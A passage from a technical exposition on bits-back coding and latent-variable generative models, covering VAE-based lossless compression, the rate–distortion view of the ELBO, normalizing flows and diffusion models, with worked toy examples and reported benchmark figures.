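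In *HiLLoC*, Townsend, Bird and colleagues (2019) kept the skip connections but supplied the initial bits differently. They compressed the first five images with FLIF, an ordinary lossless image format, and used those files as spare bits. As the stack grew, they compressed small patches of images, then larger patches, then whole images. Their VAE had 24 layers of latents and could process images of any size because it was built entirely from convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position.

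Townsend and colleagues trained the model on 32 by 32 images and used it to compress 2,000 full-size ImageNet photographs. It used 3.15 bits per dimension, against a negative ELBO of 3.14. FLIF needed 3.37, WebP 3.66 and PNG 4.71. The model did better on the large photographs than on new 32 by 32 images, where its negative ELBO was 4.18. They suggest this is because pixels at the edge of an image are harder to predict, and a large image has proportionally fewer of them.

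Working compressors do not always match the negative ELBO. The BB-ANS paper predicted that compressing 64 by 64 ImageNet images with PixelVAE, a VAE whose decoder predicts pixels one after another, would take 3.66 bits per dimension. When Townsend and colleagues later built that compressor, its files took 3.94 bits per dimension, about 7 per cent more than the negative ELBO of 3.67.

### Shrinking the cost of an inexact encoder

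Even a file that matches the negative ELBO includes the extra bits that an inexact encoder adds. Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding*, reduce this excess without changing the encoder. In their simplest version, the sender

1. takes N candidate latents out of the message instead of one;
2. gives each candidate the weight p(x,z) / q(z|x), where p(x,z) = p(z) p(x|z);
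3. uses more of the message to choose one candidate, with probability proportional to its weight;
4. stores x and the chosen latent using the model, and the other candidates using the encoder.

The receiver recovers the bits used to pick all the candidates. The net length is minus the log of the average weight, which approaches p(x) as the number of candidates N grows.

In the earlier example, the encoder for the letter b gives z = 0 a probability of 0.9, although the true posterior is even. Ordinary bits-back coding then needs 1.53 bits for b on average, compared with an ideal of 1. Using two candidates lowers the average to 1.40 bits, and using ten lowers it to 1.12. More candidates require more initial bits, but Ruan and colleagues found that if all the candidates are derived from one shared random number, the initial bits grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

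Their savings ranged from 2 to 19 per cent. On handwritten digits, 50 candidates cut the rate from 0.236 to 0.228 bits per pixel. When they used a model trained on digits to compress letters, the rate fell from 0.310 to 0.280, a saving of nearly 10 per cent. An encoder is likely to be less accurate on data unlike its training set, which leaves more excess length to remove. The largest saving came from a version for sequences, tested on a collection of folk tunes.

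### Encoders with nothing to refund

If the encoder always gives the same latent for the same x, the sender recovers no bits and the method reduces to the two-part code. That code can still be practical. Yang and colleagues describe a compressor trained directly for two-part coding that decoded much faster than pixel-by-pixel models but used about 20 per cent more bits.

In most neural codecs for lossy compression, which reproduces an image only approximately, the encoder network outputs a list of numbers, the program rounds them to integers, and an entropy coder stores the integers. Rounding always gives the same result, so it leaves no choice that could carry spare bits. During training, designers imitate rounding by adding uniform noise over an interval of width 1. The noise has density 1 throughout that interval, so its log density is 0. *Multi-Sample Training for Neural Image Compression*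 (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) accordingly labels the term for recovered bits in the training objective "bits-back rate: 0". A lossy receiver would have trouble getting spare bits back anyway, since it never recovers x exactly.

Many lossy codecs have a second latent, the hyperlatent, which describes how the integers are distributed. This is the one part of the codec where the sender could use bits-back coding, because the receiver recovers the integers exactly. Ruan and colleagues saved more than 15 per cent over ordinary bits-back coding in some small experiments of this kind, but found no significant improvement with a full-size published codec. One such codec's designers report that the hyperlatent accounts for only a small fraction of the bits, so there is little to gain there.

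### Rates and speeds in 2025 and 2026

The best file sizes have continued to fall. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports 2.37 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, using BB-ANS with a diffusion model, which has a long chain of latents, each as large as the image. HiLLoC reached 3.56 on the same images in 2019, and FLIF takes more than 4. HiLLoC used much the same coding method, so the improvement since then comes mainly from better models.

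The initial bits are still a problem. The 2025 diffusion paper says they make single-image compression inefficient, and *Proteus* (2026), on compressing laser-scanner data, describes bits-back coding as limited to whole datasets unless something else supplies those bits. Models without latents lead in text compression, where each symbol follows naturally from the ones before it. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the top two entries in the Large Text Compression Benchmark are variants of CMIX and NNCP, which predict the next symbol and have no bits to recover.

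Speed depends mostly on the networks. HiLLoC took about 29 seconds for a 500 by 374 pixel photograph on a desktop computer with a 2016 graphics card. Townsend and colleagues had already made the ANS step nearly a thousand times faster by processing many numbers at once, so most of the remaining time was spent running the networks. VAEs can decompress faster than pixel-by-pixel models because they can compute all the pixels in parallel. Yang and colleagues describe a different kind of model, the probabilistic circuit, that ran about ten times faster than the bits-back compressors available at the time.

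Some of the clearest recent uses of bits-back coding involve no learned latent. *Lossless Compression of Vector IDs for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) applies it to the lists of item numbers in search databases, where the order of a list doesn't matter. The sender treats the order as a latent and uses spare bits to choose it. A list of 1,000 distinct items has 1,000! possible orders, so the choice can carry about 8,500 bits, or 8.5 per item. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) describes a similar saving of up to 5 to 7 per cent on the weights of language models, where the sender uses spare bits to choose a rotation of the weights that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. ANS is also a bits-back code, and *Singular Relative Entropy Coding with Bits-Back Rejection Sampling* (2026) calls it the method's most widespread application. In the three-letter example,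 b has two numbers in every run of four, and the message stored so far determines which of them the coder uses.

All of these experiments measure compressed file size. The BB-ANS paper reports bits per pixel for its VAEs but does not test whether their latents distinguish a 3 from an 8. In the database lists, the latent is an arbitrary order that contains no information about which items are in the list, and the code is shorter because the receiver recovers the bits used to choose that order.

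## Why can equally short codes put anything from nothing to everything in the latent?

In the bits-back code for a, b and c, the coin has a rate of half a bit and the letter then takes one more bit. Other latent-variable models of the same letters give a code of the same length but divide the 1.5 bits differently.

One of them keeps the coin, but its decoder gives a, b and c their overall probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 whichever side comes up. The letter then gives no evidence about the coin, so the true posterior equals the prior. The sender transmits 1 bit for the coin, the receiver recovers 1 spare bit from it, and the letter takes 1.5 bits.

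Another gives z three possible values, with prior probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its decoder turns each value into a different letter, so the latent is a copy of the data. Sending z takes 1.5 bits on average, with no bits back because each letter allows only one z. The letter then takes no additional bits.

| Model | Rate R | Distortion D | R + D | I(x;z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder ignores z | 0 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |
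| Coin with two letters per side | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Latent copies the letter | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All three models give each letter its true probability, and in all three the encoder is the true posterior. A million letters take about 1.5 million bits with any of them. Since likelihood depends only on p(x), the three models have the same likelihood on every dataset. Comparing their likelihoods on more training data or a held-out test set therefore can't show which latent is most useful.

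Another family of models covers the cases in between. The latent identifies the letter with probability λ and is blank otherwise. When it is blank, the decoder uses the letters' overall probabilities. The rate is 1.5λ bits and the distortion is 1.5(1 − λ) bits, so the total is 1.5 bits for every λ from 0 to 1.

### Every encoder is optimal for some model

Ferenc Huszár made the general argument in a 2017 blog post, *Is maximum likelihood useful for representation learning?* It rests on a factorisation that also appears in Huszár's slides *a roadmap for Principled Deep Learning*:

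p(x,z) = p(x) p(z|x).

The likelihood depends only on p(x), while the representation is p(z|x). If nothing restricts the model, p(x) can match the true data distribution and any choice of p(z|x) gives the same likelihood. *Representation Learning with Latent Variable Models* (2023), a blog post that takes up Huszár's argument, describes high likelihood and useful representations as orthogonal directions in this unrestricted case.

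Bayes' rule supplies the rest of the model. Starting from any encoder q(z|x),

1. set the prior p(z) to the aggregated posterior;
2. set the decoder to p(x|z) = p(x) q(z|x) / p(z), where p(x) is the true data distribution.

Alemi and colleagues prove that these are the best prior and the best decoder for that encoder. The rate is then the average of log [q(z|x) / p(z)], which is by definition the mutual information I(x;z). The distortion is the average of −log p(x) − log [q(z|x) / p(z)], which is H − I(x;z), so the two add up to H for any encoder.

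With the fair-coin model, the crude encoder that always picks z = 0 for a and b and z = 1 for c wasted half a bit per letter. The recipe changes the prior to 3/4 for z = 0 and 1/4 for z = 1. It also changes the decoder so that z = 0 gives a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3, and z = 1 always gives c. The rate is now 0.81 bits and the distortion 0.69 bits, which add up to 1.5, so the same encoder no longer wastes any bits.

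The same construction works even for absurd encoders. An encoder for black-and-white images could output only whether the number of black pixels is odd or even. With the right prior and decoder, it would still be part of an optimal code, although the decoder would have to be extremely complicated.

### The rate–distortion plane

Alemi and colleagues plot every model as a point, with its rate on one axis and its distortion on the other. The bounds H − D ≤ I(x;z) ≤ R imply that R + D is at least H, so no model lies below the line D = H − R. Every point on that line has the same ELBO, −H.

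At one end of the line, where R = 0 and D = H, the latent carries no information about the data and the decoder models the data by itself. Alemi and colleagues call this the auto-decoding limit. The other end, where R = H and D = 0, is the auto-encoding limit, in which the latent holds everything needed to rebuild the data. The three models of the letters lie at one end, a third of the way along, and at the other end.

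A model above the line has a longer code than necessary because its prior differs from the aggregated posterior, its decoder differs from the real distribution of the data behind each latent, or both. If the prior differs, the rate exceeds the mutual information by the KL divergence between them. If the decoder differs, the distortion exceeds H − I(x;z) by the KL divergence between the two distributions, averaged over latents. For the crude encoder with the fair-coin model, the first gap is 0.19 bits and the second is 0.31 bits, which add up to the wasted half bit. A high rate doesn't prove that the latent is informative, because a badly matched prior raises the rate without adding information.

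Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, put both gaps into one formula. They multiply the rate by a weight β, as in the β-VAE, a variant of the VAE in which the designer chooses this weight. Their version concerns a language model's responses to prompts. Without the prompt, it reads

D + βR = H + (β − 1) I(x;z) + decoder gap + β × prior gap.

The ELBO is the case β = 1, where the mutual information cancels. Once both gaps are zero, the ELBO has the same value however much information the latent carries.

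Other values of β break the tie, but never in favor of the coin. At β = 1.1, the three models of the letters have losses of 1.5, 1.55 and 1.65, so the model that ignores z has the lowest. At β = 0.9, the losses are 1.5, 1.45 and 1.35, so the copy has the lowest. Alemi and colleagues make the same point about any family of models flexible enough to reach the line.

In practice, networks do not reach the whole line. The best points a given architecture can reach form a curve above it, which researchers trace by training the same model at several values of β. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) still uses this method.

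### The toy problem

Alemi and colleagues first tested the argument on data whose true latent they knew, the flip of a weighted coin that lands on one side 70 per cent of the time. Each side has its own bell curve. A number is drawn from the curve for the side that came up, and the observed x is whichever of 30 bins the number falls into. They set the overlap of the curves so that x and the coin share 0.5 nats of mutual information, or about 0.72 bits.

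Their model had a latent with 30 possible values and an adjustable prior, so it could have copied the bin exactly or ignored the latent altogether. They trained it on effectively unlimited data, either with the ordinary ELBO or by minimising the distortion plus a penalty for any difference between the rate and a target of 0.5 nats.

| Training | Fits the data distribution? | Rate | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
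| ELBO | yes | 0.0002 nats | one cluster, both sides of the coin mixed |
| Target rate of 0.5 nats | yes | 0.4999 nats | two clusters, with about 70% and 30% of the data |

Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results. ELBO training found the best possible value of its objective, so the optimisation succeeded, but the trained model's latent contained no information.

The second row is weaker evidence for the remedy than it looks. The target of 0.5 nats came from the true process, which nobody knows for real data, although Alemi and colleagues think a reasonable target is usually easy to guess. The rate alone also can't have produced the two clusters, since many other latents carry 0.5 nats. The restricted form of the encoder and decoder, which had 60 parameters each, or the course of training must have ruled out the other latents.

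### Twelve architectures on handwritten digits

The larger experiment used a fixed black-and-white version of MNIST. Alemi and colleagues combined two encoders, two decoders and three priors into 12 architectures. The simple decoder predicted all the pixels independently given z. The powerful one, PixelCNN++, predicted each pixel from z and the pixels before it. The priors were an isotropic Gaussian, a more flexible distribution learned by a neural network, and the VampPrior, a mixture of the encoder's outputs for a set of learned artificial inputs. They trained these models in 209 runs, with β ranging from 0.1 to 10.

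With the simple encoder, the powerful decoder and the VampPrior, four settings of β gave very different latents. All figures are in nats per image.

| β | R | D | R + D | What reconstructions keep from the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | nothing: an 8 can come back as a 3 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | the digit and the width of its strokes |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | the digit and its style |
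| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | nearly every pixel |

The totals in the first two rows differ by 0.3 nats, which is less than half a bit out of about 116 bits per image. Yet the latent in the first row contains no information about the image, whereas the latent in the second, which Alemi and colleagues call a semantic encoder, comes close to what people want from a representation. The best total in all 209 runs was 80.2 nats, from a model with R = 0, so picking the run with the best ELBO would have meant picking an empty latent.

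The codes in the bottom two rows are far longer, so with these networks the ELBO heavily penalized latents that held nearly everything. Alemi and colleagues were surprised that all their architectures did badly at high rates, and they suspect that the priors were too weak to match the aggregated posterior there. The full tie, from nothing to everything, is therefore a result about unrestricted models. In the experiments, only part of the range is nearly tied, though Alemi and colleagues show four models with almost identical ELBOs whose reconstructions range from digits that faithfully copy the input's style to digits unrelated to the input.

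A latent that held everything would not have been ideal. Making the pixels purely black or white involved random choices with an entropy of about 22 nats per image, so more than a quarter of the information in an exact copy would be noise.

On a second dataset, Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from many alphabets, the best total was 90.37 nats, with a rate of only 0.77. Fourteen models had totals below 91.2, and their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats. Models whose code lengths differed by less than 1 per cent thus had rates that differed by a factor of more than a thousand. Alemi and colleagues urge researchers to report rate and distortion separately, since the likelihood alone doesn't show this difference.

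### Does a limited model settle the question?

Real networks cannot represent every prior and decoder that Huszár's argument allows. A given architecture has its own curve on the rate–distortion plane. If the curve bends, one point on it has the best ELBO, so in practice maximizing the ELBO favors a particular amount of information in the latent.

Alemi and colleagues agree that the chosen point is where the curve has a slope of −1, so removing one nat from the rate adds one nat to the distortion. They add that its position depends sensitively on the architecture and on the relative power of the encoder, decoder and prior.

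A two-pixel example shows how the decoder can determine whether the shortest code uses the latent. Suppose both pixels are always the same colour, black half of the time and white half of the time, so the entropy is 1 bit. A decoder that treats the pixels independently needs 2 bits if the latent is empty. If the latent holds the colour, the rate is 1 bit and the distortion is zero, so the total is 1 bit. The shortest code for this decoder therefore has an informative latent. A decoder that predicts the second pixel from the first needs 1 bit in total whether the latent is empty or holds the colour.

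*Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026) gives a general form of the first case. If the decoder models the parts of the data as independent given z, the model can match the data only if its rate is at least the amount of information needed to describe the correlations between them. This amount is 1 bit in the two-pixel example. When it grows with the size of the system, a VAE with only a few latent dimensions and a smooth prior fails to fit the data.

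The MNIST results follow the same pattern. With β = 1, architectures with powerful decoders learned latents unrelated to the input, while those with simple decoders learned latents that recorded both the digit and its style. Changing the encoder or the prior had no systematic effect on the curves. Semantic encoders, which lie between the two groups, hardly ever appeared at β = 1. The paper reports one such architecture out of twelve in one figure caption and none in another. The run in the table with R = 6.2 was helped by a training schedule that gradually raised the weight on the rate.

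In *Is the Likelihood-based Deep Generative Modeling appropriate for Representation Learning?*, Tomczak (2021) accepts Huszár's argument that likelihood gives no incentive to learn useful representations, but doubts that this is a fault. He thinks likelihood may be a good general objective and that researchers should concentrate on how they parameterise the model. Huszár asks why VAEs find good representations when their objective does not require them, and lists as an open question whether variational methods have a useful regularising effect.

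In this reply, the architecture rather than the code length explains what the latent contains. A designer who limits the decoder can make the shortest code use its latent, and the ELBO then helps find that code. But the designer can't use the ELBO to choose that limit, because a better decoder can shorten the code while emptying the latent.

The objection also becomes weaker as generators improve. A decoder that can reproduce the whole data distribution from a single value of z can reach the shortest code with an empty latent, and a modern language model comes close to this from the start. Altabaa and Lafferty first trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on six kinds of small problem, each with three valid methods of solution. To add four numbers, for example, the model could work from left to right, from right to left, or in pairs. They then added a latent, hoping it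 would represent the choice of method.

The language model already produced the right mixture of methods without a latent, so ignoring z was both optimal for the ELBO and close to the starting point. After ELBO training, the adapted model gave valid solutions, but the latent carried less information than it had at the start and was only weakly related to the method the model used. Altabaa and Lafferty tested this relationship by reusing a latent drawn for one problem on another of the same kind and checking whether the model used the same method. Even before they added the latent, a linear probe could read the method from the language model's internal activations. The tasks are synthetic, so the experiment cannot show how often a model ignores its latent with open-ended text.

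### Equal rates, different contents

Even if a designer fixes both the rate and the distortion, the latent can hold quite different things. For example, the coin and the blank-or-letter latent with λ = 1/3 both have R = 0.5 and D = 1. Someone who sees only the latent would do as follows on a question about the letter.

| Question | Correct answers with the coin | Correct answers with the blank-or-letter latent |
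|---|---|---|
| Is the letter b? | 50% | 67% |
| If it isn't b, is it a or c? | 100% | 67% |

The coin is perfect for the second question but no better than guessing for the first, because b is equally likely on both sides. Neither latent is better in general, and the rate and distortion don't help in choosing between them.

Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018), in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*, illustrate this with images. One model might store the positions of objects in the latent and leave their appearance to the decoder. Another might produce blurry reconstructions from a latent that reveals more about which objects are present. The second could have a lower rate and a higher distortion yet be better for classifying images, while the first would be better for locating objects. They also point out that the latent can contain the right information in the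 wrong form. The later predictor is often linear, in which case information that a linear rule cannot extract is of little use. They therefore treat usefulness as a third axis, separate from rate and distortion, and conclude that nobody can guarantee a representation will be useful for a task without knowing the task in advance.

*Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree* (Hayashi, 2026) constructs two VAEs that match on far more than total code length. Some systems divide a VAE's latent space into numbered codes, with one rule for the code the encoder writes and another for the code the decoder side reads. In Hayashi's construction, the latent space is a square with a uniform prior, cut into a grid of, say, three rows and three columns, where the row is the written code and the column is the read code. One VAE's encoder places the data in the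 three diagonal cells, so the two codes always agree, while the other's uses three off-diagonal cells, so they never do. Both VAEs reconstruct every input perfectly, have the same rate and the same ELBO on every example, and generate the same data.

Hayashi built this pair by hand, and a table comparing written and read codes would show the difference. Trained models can have a milder form of the problem. In a VAE trained on MNIST, the two codes agreed for 77 per cent of latents encoded from real images but only 52.5 per cent of latents drawn from the prior.

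## What happens when the latent has as many dimensions as the data?

A latent needs only three values to copy one of three letters. Photographs and sound recordings are closer to long lists of continuous numbers, and a latent with as many coordinates as the list has numbers can copy the whole list. A VAE with a latent that size can store almost any amount of information about the data and still reach the shortest possible code.

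### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each data point x is a pair of independent, normally distributed measurements, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, so that x follows N(0, I). The latent z is also a pair of numbers, with the usual prior N(0, I). The decoder is N(Wz, s²I), where W = √(1 − s²) U and U is any rotation of the plane. It shrinks the latent, rotates it and adds noise of variance s² to each coordinate.

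This model matches the data exactly for every rotation and for every s² above 0 and up to 1. The shrunken, rotated latent has covariance (1 − s²)I, the noise adds s²I, and the sum is I. By Bayes' rule, the inverse of the posterior's covariance is I + WᵀW/s², which simplifies to I/s², and the posterior is

p(z|x) = N(Wᵀx, s²I).

A standard VAE encoder can represent this posterior exactly, so the average code length is the entropy of the data, log(2πe) = 2.84 nats, whatever s² and U are. (This is the entropy of a density. Rounding each measurement to steps of 0.001 would add 2 × ln 1000 = 13.8 nats to every code length below.)

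The rate does depend on s². It is the encoder's KL divergence from the prior, averaged over the data, and equals −log s². Because the aggregated posterior equals the prior, the mutual information between the data and the latent is also −log s².

| Noise variance s² | Rate R = I(x;z) | Distortion D | R + D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 2.84 nats | 2.84 nats |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.45 | 2.84 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
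| 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.77 | 2.84 |

At s² = 1 the matrix W is zero and the decoder ignores the latent. At s² = 0.01 each latent coordinate has a correlation of 0.995 with some direction in the data, so z is nearly a copy of x. The mutual information grows without limit as s² approaches 0, because a continuous measurement has infinitely many digits to copy. (The distortion turns negative only because it is the log of a density. With the 0.001 grid, it would be 12.0 nats in the last row.)

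Despite all this information, the latent is no more useful than the raw data. When s² is below 1, the encoder's mean Wᵀx is x rotated and rescaled, so a linear probe can predict as much from it as from x. The rotation is also arbitrary, since the prior is the same in every direction and the code length doesn't depend on the rotation. With no rotation, each latent coordinate follows one measurement, while a rotation of 45 degrees makes one coordinate follow the sum of the two measurements and the other their difference.

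A smaller latent doesn't fix this. If z is a single number, Wz adds variation along only one line, while the noise adds it equally in all directions. The total variation is equal in all directions, as it is in the data, only if W = 0, so the shortest code ignores the latent. If the decoder could have a separate noise variance for each measurement, the single latent could copy one measurement to any precision, and the code would again be equally short whether or not it used the latent.

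The tie between all values of s² is special to Gaussian data. In *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, Dai and Wipf (2019) studied VAEs with Gaussian encoders and decoders whose networks can be as complex as necessary. They proved that if the data have a density that is nonzero everywhere in their space, and the latent has at least as many dimensions as the data, such a VAE can approximate the data distribution as closely as one likes, with an encoder that matches the posterior. They also proved that, unless the data are exactly Gaussian, whatever the decoder's noise level, reducing it far enough gives a shorter code. The best noise variance is therefore zero, where the decoder rebuilds every x perfectly and the latent is a full copy of the data in new coordinates.

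### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow starts from the full copy. It is a generative model built on an invertible function f that turns a data point x into a latent z = f(x) with the same number of dimensions. To generate data, the program draws z from a simple prior and applies the inverse function. The code length of x is

−log p(x) = −log p(z) − log |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and its determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes volume near x. For example, if x is normal with a standard deviation of 3, the function f(x) = x/3 turns it into a standard normal. The determinant is 1/3, so the second term adds log 3, or 1.10 nats, to every code length, which is exactly how much more entropy x has than z.

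The function has to be easy to invert, and its Jacobian determinant has to be easy to compute. Many flows achieve this with coupling layers. Each layer splits the coordinates into two halves and leaves the first half unchanged. It multiplies the second half by some factors and adds some shifts, all of which a neural network computes from the first half. The inverse can recompute the same factors and shifts because the first half has not changed. Since each layer changes only half of the coordinates, flows stack many layers so that every coordinate eventually changes.

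A flow maps each x to exactly one z, so it needs no sum over latents and no approximate encoder. Training maximises the exact likelihood of continuous data, and there is no KL divergence between encoder and posterior to lengthen the code.

However, we learn nothing from the amount of information in the latent, because every invertible function, trained or not, keeps all the information in x. *NFMap* (2026), a method for drawing two-dimensional maps of data, initializes the last layer of each of its networks to zero, so before training the flow is the identity function and the latent equals the input. Training only rearranges the information until the latents as a whole follow the prior, and many rearrangements do this equally well. For instance, rotating the output of a trained flow leaves every likelihood unchanged, because a rotation preserves both volume and the standard normal prior.

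Researchers who want a compact latent from a flow therefore add structure to the latent or a step after training. *NFMap* divides the latent into a two-dimensional map and a remainder for whatever the map leaves out. *Learning Geometry and Topology via Multi-Chart Flows* (2025) describes flows that start from a short latent and pad it with zeros to the length of the data. In one such design, one part of the network learns to reconstruct the data accurately and another learns the density. *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows* (2025) trains a flow on recordings from nerve cells by maximum likelihood, which reliably captures the data distribution, and then extracts interpretable latent variables.

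### Compressing data with a flow

A flow's exact likelihood does not immediately give a practical code. A program can only send numbers of finite precision, and the function f maps a regular grid of x values to a distorted grid of z values. Rounding z to a regular grid would lose some of the information in x. Coding x directly by computing the probability of every possible x would take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

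Ho, Lohn and Abbeel, in *Compression with Flows via Local Bits-Back Coding*, solved the problem by adding a little artificial noise to a trained flow and treating the noisy z as a latent. With a small noise level σ, the sender

1. uses spare bits to choose a z close to f(x), from the distribution N(f(x), σ²JJᵀ);
2. stores x with the distribution N(f⁻¹(z), σ²I);
3. stores z with the prior.

The receiver undoes the steps in reverse order and gets the spare bits back. When σ is small, the noise in step 1 is very nearly the noise in step 2 after f has stretched and squeezed it, so the two densities differ only by the change in volume. In the example f(x) = x/3, the noise around z is three times narrower than the noise around x, so its density is three times higher. The bits recovered from step 1 therefore fall short of the bits spent in step 2 by log 3, which is exactly the term in the likelihood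 formula. In general, the net length is −log p(x) plus an error proportional to σ², with no further excess from an inexact encoder.

The two-dimensional Gaussian example has the same form when s² is tiny. The flow is then z = Uᵀx, the decoder adds a little noise to x, and the encoder adds the same noise to z.

Pixel values are whole numbers, so coding them to many decimal places would waste bits. Ho, Lohn and Abbeel avoid this by using bits-back coding a second time. The sender uses spare bits to choose random decimals for each pixel, and the flow encodes the result. The receiver rounds down to get the pixel and recovers the spare bits from the decimals. The flow's code length for whole-number data is therefore also a variational bound, even though the flow's density is exact.

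They tested the method on Flow++, one of the best flows at the time.

| Bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length according to the model | 3.116 | 3.871 | 3.701 |
| Length with local bits-back coding | 3.118 | 3.875 | 3.703 |

The match is much closer than with most VAE compressors, but the method needs around 40 spare bits per dimension to start encoding 32 × 32 ImageNet images. That is five times the size of an uncompressed image, whereas Bit-Swap needs about 2.5 bits per dimension. The general version of the algorithm, which computes the whole Jacobian, took more than 22 minutes to encode one 64 × 64 image, while a version that handles the flow layer by layer took 0.7 seconds.

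### Diffusion models

A diffusion model has far more latent coordinates than the data have dimensions. Its latents are copies of the data with increasing amounts of noise, and a neural network learns to remove the noise step by step. Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Diffusion Models*, treat it as a very deep VAE. (This is Diederik Kingma, who also co-wrote the original VAE paper.) The encoder for the latent at time t is

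q(z_t|x) = N(α_t x, σ_t² I),

where t runs from 0, the least noise, to 1, the most. No neural network looks at x to decide what to put in the latent. The only thing that the encoder can learn is the noise schedule, which sets α and σ at each time. In their experiments α_t² = 1 − σ_t², which makes each latent the same as the latent in the two-dimensional Gaussian example with no rotation and s² = σ_t².

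To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and moves from each latent to a slightly less noisy one. The code length has a part for the noisiest latent, which is close to zero, a part for all the steps in between, and a part for the data given the least noisy latent. With infinitely many steps, the middle part becomes

½ ∫ (average squared error of the denoised image) dv,

where v is the signal-to-noise ratio, α²/σ², and the integral runs from its lowest to its highest value. Gaussian data again give a check. With two dimensions, the best possible denoiser has a squared error of 2/(1 + v), and half its integral from 0 to v is log(1 + v). Since 1 + v = 1/s² in this case, the result is −log s², the rate in the first table.

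The formula depends on the noise schedule only through its endpoints. Two schedules that start and end at the same noise levels give the same code length and, up to a rescaling, the same latents. The designer's spacing of the steps therefore determines how many bits the model uses at each one. *Flux as a Codec* (2026) reports that two common ways of adding noise likewise have equal ideal rates at equal signal-to-noise ratios but spread the bits differently over the steps.

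These models code images very well. The table lists results for Kingma and colleagues' models and earlier ones, in bits per dimension on test images, without data augmentation.

| Model | Kind | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow++ | flow | 3.08 | 3.86 | 3.69 |
| Very Deep VAE | VAE | 2.87 | 3.80 | 3.52 |
| Sparse Transformer | predicts pixels one by one | 2.80 | | 3.44 |
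| Variational diffusion model | diffusion | 2.65 | 3.72 | 3.40 |

Kingma and colleagues also compressed CIFAR-10 with BB-ANS. With 500 steps, the model's bound was 2.69 bits per dimension and the actual files took 2.72. Doubling the number of steps improved the bound to 2.67, but the files stayed at 2.72, and coding them took twice as many passes through the network.

Later diffusion models have shortened the code further. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* reaches 2.37 bits per dimension, about 13 per cent less than those files. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports the best likelihoods yet on ImageNet at three image sizes, after about 300,000 training steps where earlier work needed millions. Flow matching, which trains a flow to carry noise gradually to data, does somewhat worse on this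 measure. *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence* (2026) lowered flow matching's result on CIFAR-10 from 2.99 to 2.85 bits per dimension.

This compression does not require a latent that summarises the image. The CIFAR-10 model of Kingma and colleagues learned to add noise to its least noisy latent that is only about a sixth as large as the gap between neighbouring colour values, so that latent is almost identical to the image. The noisier latents contain less information about the image, but only because random noise has covered part of it. Anything useful that a diffusion model has learned about images is in the layers of the denoising network, which are not latents in the sense of the ELBO.

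Code length also gives a lot of weight to details that nobody can see. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) splits the code length of its CIFAR-10 model into a rate of 1.78 bits per dimension and a distortion of 1.97. Images reconstructed from the rate portion alone differ from the originals by less than one colour value out of 255 on average, so more than half of the code describes invisible differences. Kingma and colleagues found a related conflict between code length and the quality of generated images. Their CIFAR-10 model, trained for code length, scored 7.41 on FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). Giving more weight to the noisier latents during training improved the score to 4.0, but the objective was then no longer a code length.

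DiffC, a family of lossy codecs, turns the split between rate and distortion into a compression method. The sender transmits noisy latents using random numbers shared with the receiver. *Few-step Generative Models as Lossy Compression* (2026) explains that the code length of each latent is a KL divergence, so the total code length follows from the negative ELBO of a pretrained model.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

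Real data rarely vary in as many ways as they have dimensions. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but photographs of a single object on a turntable vary only in the angle. They lie on a curve in the space of all possible images, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. More generally, data may lie on or near a manifold, a surface of r dimensions inside a space of d dimensions. Ideally, a VAE with more than r latent dimensions would learn r from the data.

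Dai and Wipf argue that it can, provided training also adjusts the decoder's noise variance, γ. To see their argument in terms of bits, suppose the model reconstructs the data almost perfectly and γ is very small.

- Each of the d data coordinates saves about ½ log(1/γ) nats, because the decoder's density is concentrated near the right value.
- Each latent coordinate that the decoder relies on costs about ½ log(1/γ) nats, because the encoder has to pin it down more precisely as γ shrinks.
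- A latent coordinate that the decoder ignores costs nothing, because the encoder can output the prior.

With k latent coordinates in use, the code length is therefore about −½(d − k) log(1/γ), plus terms that stay bounded. The model needs at least r coordinates for accurate reconstruction, and each extra one adds 4.6 nats at γ = 0.0001 and more at smaller γ, so the shortest code uses exactly r. When the data fill the whole space, d and r are equal and the dominant term vanishes, which is why s² could take any value in the Gaussian example.

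Their trained models behaved largely as predicted. On MNIST and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photos, some latent directions had an encoder variance near 0, and adding noise along them changed the reconstructed image a great deal. Others had a variance near 1, and adding noise along them had no visible effect.

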